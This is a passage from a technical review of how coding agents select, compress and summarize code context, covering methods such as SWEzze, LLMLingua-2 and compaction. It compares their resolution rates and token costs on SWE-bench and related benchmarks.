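| BM25, pieces | 58.3% | 100% | 86.7% | 29.0% | 34.0% |
| Dense retrieval, pieces | 57.9% | 100% | 78.3% | 22.7% | 33.7% |
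| SweRank | 71.7% | 100% | 97.3% | 43.0% | 45.0% |
| Gold files only | 97.0% | 100% | 97.7% | 49.3% | 46.3% |
| No code | 0% | – | 42.0% | 8.7% | 13.0% |

An issue from Twine, a tool for publishing Python packages, illustrates both kinds of loss. In Python, an `f` in front of a string fills in the values named in braces. A user reported that some error messages lacked the `f`, so people saw the braces instead of the values. The fix was in `twine/sdist.py`. BM25 filled the prompt with the project's issue templates, which share the report's wording, and the model wrote its patch by guessing at lines it had never seen. LLMLingua-2 kept the right file but deleted quotation marks and `f` prefixes, so the model tried to rewrite a line that doesn't exist, and the patch didn't apply. Given the whole file, the same model fixed the bug.

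The researchers picked this example from only four like it, but both problems were common. The two code searches returned none of the files to edit on more than a quarter of the issues, compared with 3.4% for the selector. On one issue, the report was a shell script that ran two commands of a data-versioning tool, and both searches returned tests for those commands instead of the code that implements them. LLMLingua-2's patch didn't apply on 28 of the 48 issues that it failed and the selector resolved with GPT-5.6.

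The methods differ in which files they show and in how intact they leave the text, so the researchers also varied each factor separately. When they deleted a fifth of the tokens from every line of the selector's prompts, GPT-5.6's resolution rate fell by 9.7 percentage points. They then gave LongCodeZip the selector's candidate files to shorten, and the resolution rate was 44.7%, one point higher than the selector's. LongCodeZip therefore did worse in the main comparison because it lost files that mattered. Deleting whole lines and blocks did no measurable harm when it started from the right files. The researchers recommend choosing the files well, then cutting whole lines if the prompt must be shorter.

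The selector and SweRank are too close to rank. With GPT-5.6, the selector resolved 23 issues that SweRank didn't, and SweRank resolved 21 that the selector didn't. Rerunning the same prompts changed between 8.7% and 18.9% of outcomes. The selector's lead over LLMLingua-2 with Claude is also fragile (p = 0.027). Its lead over the ordinary searches is much larger, at least 9.3 points with either model.

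The number of files the selector names matters more than how it reaches agreement. A single answer, cut to the same number of files, resolved 42.7% of issues with GPT-5.6 and 48.3% with Claude. The selector costs about 15 cents per issue with GPT-5.6, while the compressors cost 17 or 18 cents because they must build a larger prompt before shortening it.

### Learning which pieces a fix needs

Once the location of an edit is known, the remaining choice is how much supporting code to include. In *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026) trained a small model called SWEzze to make this choice. They wanted examples of what they call a minimal sufficient context, which is enough for a model to write a working patch but is no longer enough if any one piece is removed.

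SWEzze learned to predict which pieces of code to keep in a prompt from examples found by a search. The search started with the code that Agentless had gathered for an issue. A genetic algorithm tried combinations of files and functions from it, mixing and altering the promising ones, until at least half of the patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B passed the tests. The program then tried deleting files, then functions, then blocks, and kept every deletion that left the repair working. The search used the developers' fix and the failing tests as hints, so it works only on bugs that somebody has already fixed. SWEzze itself uses only the issue and the location of the fault.

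The search succeeded on 3,157 of 10,000 past issues. About four of the roughly 50 pieces of code per issue were necessary. The share of necessary pieces fell from more than 11% in the smallest contexts to less than 2% in those with over 200 pieces. Data classes and type definitions were necessary most often (39%) and general utilities least often (7%).

Without the genetic search, the researchers could only trim contexts that already led to a working patch, and they ended up with 52.7% fewer examples. So in more than half of the successful cases, the model apparently failed when given all the code but succeeded when given only part of it. This figure overstates the effect of distraction, because each combination of code gave the model another chance and the hints steered the search towards the right code.

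The researchers then tested SWEzze on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many each model resolved.

| Supporting code in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the issue and the fault's location | 262 | 231 | 193 |
| Everything Agentless gathered | 266 | 239 | 200 |
| Shortened by LLMLingua-2 | 272 | 245 | 193 |
| Shortened by LongCodeZip | 284 | 238 | 199 |
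| Shortened by SWEzze | 289 | 261 | 210 |

With all the supporting code in the prompt, the models solved only four to eight more issues. SWEzze removed about five-sixths of that code and gained 23, 22 and 10 issues with the three models. Two identical runs on 500 issues can easily differ by 13, so the two larger gains, with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, are probably real, but the gain of 10 with Qwen could be chance. SWEzze's lead of five issues over LongCodeZip with GPT-5.2 could also be chance.

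LLMLingua-2 did no clear harm here, although it hurt performance in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. Damaged text matters most when the model has to quote it. The likely reason for the difference is that Agentless had already supplied the place to edit, and the compressors worked on the code around it.

SWEzze's largest advantage is in keeping code that doesn't look like the issue. One bug in the plotting library Matplotlib involved the resolution of figures on a Mac. The fix depended on how the library scales that resolution, and a single line in another function showed this scaling. SWEzze kept the line, and GPT-5.2 worked out the fix. LongCodeZip and SWE-Pruner dropped the line, and the resulting patches failed.

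A shortened context can also distract the model. One Django issue required setting a maximum length on the username field of a login form. GPT-5.2 succeeded both when given the full context and when given no supporting code. LongCodeZip and SWE-Pruner discarded most of the code but kept a function that checks whether a field is hidden, and the model added the same unnecessary check to its patch. Jia and colleagues looked at 30 issues that GPT-5.2 resolved with the full context but not with a compressed one, and attributed 17 of the failures to broken syntax, 8 to confusion between similar pieces of code, and 5 to distracting code that the compressor had kept.

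### Code that goes missing after the search

A program can find the right code and then cut some or all of it while assembling the prompt. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *VITAL-RAG* on 16,490 Java and Python completion tasks from RepoBench, a benchmark that labels the code each task needs from another file. That code was among the five chosen search results on 64.2% of the tasks but appeared complete in the 4,096-token prompt on only 39.6%.

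The researchers obtained these figures after correcting for repetition in the search results. A search index often stores several versions of the same function, such as its header, its body and a call to it. If three of the top five results are versions of `round_money()`, there is little room for anything from `refunds.py`. Without the correction, the top five results covered fewer than three distinct functions or classes on average, and the needed code remained complete in only 25.1% of prompts.

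The rest of the loss came from the way the program cut long pieces to fit. The researchers' replacement gives each piece

tokens = min(tokens it needs, 1,024, tokens left − 128 × pieces still to come)

If five pieces each need 1,500 tokens and the budget is 4,096, the first three get 1,024 each, the fourth gets 896 and the last gets 128. Within its share, each piece shows its path and header, then the lines around the words that match the task. With the same five results, this method kept the needed code on 63.7% of the tasks, in prompts that were 36% shorter. Doubling the budget to 8,192 tokens with the old way of cutting kept it on only about 41%, so the prompt hadn't been too small.

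The effect on working code is less certain. Lu and colleagues had models write 355 functions that depend on the surrounding project, with one attempt at each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the tests on 233 with their method and on 194 with the best alternative. GPT-5.4 passed on 205 and 197, and Qwen3-8B on 77 and 75, differences that could be due to chance. The alternatives were also approximations of other groups' systems.

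### Would a longer prompt have distracted the model?

Some methods fill 14,000 tokens better than others, but an equal-budget comparison can't show whether 14,000 tokens is the right amount, because it holds length constant.

Yang and colleagues ran a few longer prompts. When the prompt included every file that either of the two answers named, GPT-5.6 resolved 47.7% of the issues with 16,100 tokens, up from 43.7% with 13,800. With a full, uncut answer, it resolved 46.3% with 20,100 tokens. Claude's score fell from 46.7% with 27,100 tokens to 43.0% with 37,000. The longer prompts contained different files as well as more text, and only the gain to 47.7% is larger than chance would easily produce.

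They also statistically compared all the GPT-5.6 prompts for each issue. Among prompts with the same gold-file recall and verbatim share, each doubling in length was associated with a resolution rate about two points lower. This is weak evidence that extra code does harm, and the methods that produced the longer prompts also differed in other ways.

All of these prompts are much smaller than the million-token windows of current models. Adding files in stages to the selector's own prompts, as LongSWE-Bench could do with its issues, would directly test whether narrowing improves the score. If the score stayed the same as files were added, narrowing would mainly save money.

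### When the choice is wrong

Narrowing the prompt can leave out code that the fix needs. With GPT-5.6, the selector's prompts for 70% of the issues showed every line that the developers changed, and the model resolved 52% of those issues. The prompts for another 26% were missing at least one changed line, and the model resolved 28% of those issues. The prompts for the remaining 4% had none of the files that contained the changed lines, and the model resolved none of those issues. Harder issues are probably more common in the last two groups, so the missing code explains only part of the difference.

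Choosing code in steps adds to the risk, because a later step can't restore a file that an earlier one dropped, as when Agentless missed Django's checks module. Fixes spread across many functions are the hardest to cover. When the developers had changed more than five functions, every method Reddy and colleagues tested found all the changed functions on fewer than one issue in ten.

Myopic edits are a particular danger when a selector asks the model which files must change, because the prompt then contains the files the model first guessed. A selector that ran on the models that overlooked Django's `ExclusionConstraint` would probably leave out its file too. Asking twice gives little protection, because the same model is likely to overlook the same files both times. The search step could help, but only if the model thinks to look for other code that uses what it is about to change. Yang and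 colleagues gave the model a single attempt and no tools, so they couldn't measure how often an agent would notice that a file was missing and open it.

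## Keeping the input short during long agent sessions

A coding agent adds to its context at every step, whereas a program that builds a single prompt selects the code only once. To fix the billing bug, an agent might open `invoices.py`, run the tests and read a long log. It might then add its own rounding to `invoices.py`, read a second log and undo the change before opening `money.py`. When it writes the right fix, its context still holds both logs and the abandoned attempt.

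### How the total grows

Each request to the model repeats everything before it. If every request adds 10,000 tokens, the first carries 10,000, the second 20,000 and the twentieth 200,000. Over all twenty requests the model reads

10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 10,000 × 210 = 2,100,000 tokens

If each request in an agent session adds 10,000 tokens and resends all the earlier ones, a session of twenty requests uses 2.1 million input tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. A session of forty requests uses 8.2 million, almost four times as many tokens for twice as many requests.

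The bill grows more slowly because providers store their computation for the repeated part. They may charge as little as a tenth of the usual price for it, according to *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025). If the repeated tokens cost a tenth as much, the 2.1 million tokens cost the same as 390,000 new ones. The discount applies only while the beginning of the prompt stays identical, so deleting or rewriting old text means paying full price for everything after it.

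Most of the added text comes from tools. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. In *SWE-Pruner*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that reading files and folders accounted for 76% of the tokens Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on SWE-bench Verified, running programs for 12% and editing for 12%.

If nothing shortens the history, it eventually exceeds the context window and the next request fails, as Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) explains for the company's coding agent. There are five common ways to shorten it, and each loses something.

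| Remedy | Procedure | What it throws away |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding old tool output (observation masking) | Replace all but the latest outputs with a placeholder, and keep the model's reasoning and commands | Files and logs read earlier, which the agent must fetch again if it needs them |
| Compaction | Have a model summarize the history, then continue from the summary | Whatever the summary omits, including exact wording |
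| Pruning tool output | Remove lines from a file or log before the model reads them | Lines that a smaller model or a set of rules judged irrelevant |
| Subagent | Give a subtask to a second model with its own context, and return only its report | Everything the second model read but didn't report |
| Fresh session | Have the agent write a plan to a file, clear the conversation and start again from the file | Everything that is in neither the plan nor the changed code |

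### Hiding old output or summarizing it

Suppose each request adds 10,000 tokens to the context, 84% of them tool output, and the agent's program hides all but the last ten outputs. The twentieth request then contains 116,000 tokens instead of 200,000. The context still grows, but only by 1,600 tokens per request.

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared this method with summarizing and with leaving the history alone, using SWE-agent on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The hiding method kept the last ten outputs. The summarizing method waited until there were 31 turns, then condensed the oldest 21 and left the last ten unchanged. Later summaries incorporated earlier ones, and the original task stayed in the context throughout. Each cell gives the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

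| Model | Full history | Old output hidden | History summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

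Hiding old output cut the cost by more than half in four of the five set-ups. In the other, the sessions were short, so there was little to hide. Summarizing saved about as much but is more complicated.

Neither method clearly made the agents better at fixing bugs. The largest gain in the table is 3.2 points, which is within the variation Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly lowers the solve rate, but their table marks both losses for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking as significant, including a nine-point loss from summarizing. They also suggest that more context becomes a liability beyond a certain point, but these scores give that little support.

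Summaries also made some sessions longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 52 turns with summaries, 44 with hidden output and 50 with the full history. The researchers suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost, partly because summarizing requests can reuse little stored computation.

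Hiding old output and summarizing it both need tuning. In a second agent, OpenHands, keeping ten outputs worked badly, and hiding matched summarizing only when the program kept 58. Combining the two methods cost 7% less than hiding alone in a test on just 50 issues, where the agent hid old output from the start and summarized only once 53 turns had built up. With the earlier settings, the combination raised costs.

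### What a summary leaves out

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested summaries by interrupting agents partway through tasks. They kept only tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. For each task, they stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models condense the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary and was allowed no more actions than the successful run had needed from that point.

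On average, the agents finished 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, they finished 68.5%. On the coding tasks alone, the average was about 74%, and 81.2% with Opus 5's summaries. These figures probably overstate how much compaction hurts ordinary coding sessions. The coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens when the researchers condensed them, far too short for a real agent to need compaction. The limit on actions was also tight, and even an agent with its full history might sometimes exceed it.

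Coding fared better than web research because an agent's edits stay on disk. The researchers measured this by also restarting the agent with no history.

| Coding tasks finished | Stopped at 25% | Stopped at 50% | Stopped at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, no history | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Code as the agent had left it, no history | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Code as the agent had left it, plus a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

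The summary did not help early on, when the agent had learned little, but it added about 14 points later. Each column is based on only about 32 tasks.

In failed runs, the summary had often left out work already done, so the agent repeated it and ran out of actions. Other summaries stated a guess as a fact, and the agent stopped too soon. In the billing example, "the error may be in `invoices.py`" could become "the error is in `invoices.py`", and the agent would have no reason to open `money.py`.

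A summary can also drop the user's rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing command-line programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appeared only in the first message, which the summary replaced. A second model checked each summary for the rules. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

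An agent can work out much of its progress from the files it has changed, but a rule such as "leave the public functions alone" may appear only in the conversation. The simplest protection is to keep the original request word for word and summarize only what follows, as Lindenbauer and colleagues did. This wouldn't protect a rule that the user adds during the session.

*CliffCompaction* (Dettmers, 2026) only cuts or drops text and never rewrites it. Each pass starts from the original history instead of an earlier condensed version, so errors can't build up. The method lowered costs by up to 50% and kept or improved scores on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

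*AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding model to decide when to summarize its history, for example after it has found the cause of a bug and before it starts editing. When the researchers ignored the trained model's requests to summarize, it passed fewer tasks. This suggests that the shorter context helped, but the model had also learned to work from summaries, so a long history was unlike what it had trained on.

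### Pruning what a tool returns

SWE-Pruner shortens text before it enters the agent's context. When the agent reads a file, it can attach a question, such as "How is authentication handled?" A model with 0.6 billion parameters scores every token for relevance to the question, averages the scores over each line and returns only the lines above a threshold. Without a question, the agent gets the whole file. Wang and colleagues trained this small model on about 61,000 pieces of code. A larger model had written the questions for them and marked the lines to keep.

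*ContextSniper* (Luk, Najafi and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the agent's broad searches. The program indexes the repository, answers a search with a few short extracts, and trims long files and logs. It stores the full originals outside the context and leaves a marker so the agent can ask for more. It updates the index after each edit, because an outdated extract of a function would be worse than none.

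| Method and agent | Tokens | Cost | Solved without it | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Pruner, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −23.1% | −26.8% | 353 of 500 | 360 of 500 |
| SWE-Pruner, GLM-4.6 | −38.3% | −36.4% | 277 of 500 | 283 of 500 |
| ContextSniper, OpenClaw | −51.5% | −36.4% | 13 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| ContextSniper, OpenCode | −40.0% | −19.0% | 30 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The savings are large in every row, and the changes in issues solved are all small enough to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues describe their result as an improvement in success rates, but gains of seven and six issues are too small to establish that. Luk and colleagues claim only an improvement in efficiency.

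Even the evidence that ContextSniper does no harm is weak. In the OpenClaw test, the grader ran without errors on only 26 of the 50 attempts without ContextSniper and 33 of the 50 with it. Among those attempts, the agent solved half the issues without ContextSniper and about a third with it. The OpenCode result includes two reruns with ContextSniper that the researchers accepted because they succeeded.

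Pruning can increase the number of tokens or steps an agent uses. ContextSniper used more tokens than the ordinary agent on five of the 50 OpenClaw tasks. On one of them, the agent kept searching, took 32 actions instead of 21 and used two and a half times as many tokens. On another, the ordinary agent had finished in five actions, so there was almost nothing to save. GLM-4.6 took 29% to 41% more steps to answer questions about a project with SWE-Pruner than without it, but used fewer tokens overall.

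Wang and colleagues also compared several methods of shortening the input on 50 issues with the same agent. The agent solved 31 with no pruning, 32 with SWE-Pruner, 28 with summaries, 27 with either LongCodeZip or LLMLingua-2, and 25 when a similarity search chose the code. Only the drop from 31 to 25 is large enough to suggest real harm.

### Fresh sessions and earlier work

Many practitioners split a job into stages and clear the context between them. HumanLayer's *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* describes a sequence of research, planning and implementation, with human review at key points, and advises keeping the context window 40% to 60% full. Code with Andrea, a programming site, recommends writing the plan to a file and giving it to a new agent, but warns that this fails when the plan is too large for one session.

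A plan written after the agent has settled on a wrong diagnosis can preserve the mistake. If the plan says "fix the rounding in `invoices.py`" but the bug is in another file, the new agent will start in the wrong place despite its clean context. Subagents carry a similar risk because the main agent sees only their reports. A subagent asked where the program computes invoice totals might not mention `refunds.py`, even if the bug is there. There is little controlled evidence on subagents in coding, and Salle and colleagues left them to future work.

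The evidence is better on passing notes from one task to the next. In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 376 GitHub issues linked to others that an agent had already attempted. On 99 of them, they varied what Claude Sonnet 4.5 could see of the earlier work. A full record of an earlier attempt averaged about 25,600 tokens, and its closing summary averaged 217.

| What the agent could read | Issues solved, of 99 | Cost per issue |
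|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier work | 26 | $0.79 |
| All the full records, choosing for itself | 26 | $0.98 |
| The full record of the related issue | 27 | $0.77 |
| All the summaries, choosing for itself | 22 | $0.91 |
| The summary of the related issue | 34 | $0.85 |

Unrestricted access to the full records raised the cost by about a quarter without helping the agent solve more issues. When the agent picked its own summaries, it found the right one only 36% of the time and solved four fewer issues, which could be chance. With the right summary, it solved eight more issues, slightly more than the usual difference between identical runs. The gain also appeared on the full set of 376 issues, where all five models tested solved 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points more with the right summary and used 14% to 28% fewer tokens.

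This is the clearest gain in correctness from any of the remedies, but it depends on somebody choosing the right summary. The summaries may also describe the fix that the agent needs, because for at least 113 of the 376 issues, the developers fixed the new issue and the earlier one with the same set of changes. Agents using one of three commercial or open-source memory tools, which search earlier work automatically, solved between 24% and 30% of the 99 issues, compared with 26% without the tools. The tools lowered the average cost to between $0.53 and $0.62.

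### Do the remedies still pay with newer models?

Salle and colleagues tested whether newer models do better when their program compacts sooner. They tried compaction limits from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on long tasks, such as reproducing the results of a research paper. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have million-token windows, scored about the same at every limit. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest limit and no more than about twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse with early compaction, scoring 0.38 on reproducing papers at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more.

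Neither the repeated summaries nor the longer context measurably hurt the two larger-window models. The test could have missed moderate effects, since it used three papers, two programs and a few model-training tasks, with two runs of each. The researchers also tried hiding old output, saving the full history to disk and having a smaller model write the summary. None of these beat an ordinary summary by the agent's own model, and some were worse. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before summarizing cut GPT-5.4's score on the papers from 0.59 to 0.43.

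The companies that build these models still shorten the context. Anthropic's guide describes this as getting the most from a limited number of tokens. According to Salle and colleagues, Anthropic also reported a 29% improvement on an internal search test from clearing old tool results, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its own model to summarize its work. Anthropic's gain may not carry over to coding, because a search agent's findings exist only in the context.

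Practitioners' reports from late 2026 are mixed. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, argues that each new model capability brings new context problems, and expects that writing clear, consistent instructions will remain hard however good the models become. Schwartz, in *Surviving the 200k-Token Lobotomy*, describes a single case in which an agent went through two compactions at about 230,000 tokens without losing a step, because it kept its progress in files and gave work to subagents. *Context Engineering in 2026* reports that its team stopped compacting an AI tutor's context, because keeping everything sometimes worked better than summarizing once the provider reused earlier computation.

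Raja (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Compact Across 15 Agents*, counted compactions in a group of agents that divide work among themselves. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, the coding agents compacted a median of 4.8 times an hour, so Raja raised their limit to 400,000. Clearing the context between tasks for a week showed no proven savings. The Claude Code documentation that Raja quotes recommends clearing before unrelated work and gives lower token use as the reason for compacting early.

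A rough estimate suggests that compaction should still save money in very long sessions. If each request adds 10,000 tokens, a million-token window fills at the hundredth request, by which time the model has read 50.5 million tokens. If the program instead cuts the context to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000, the total is about 12 million, including the requests that write the summaries. That is about a fourfold saving, which falls to less than threefold if repeated text is billed at a tenth of the price. The estimate leaves out the cost of reopening files after the context is cut, which can cancel the saving in short sessions.
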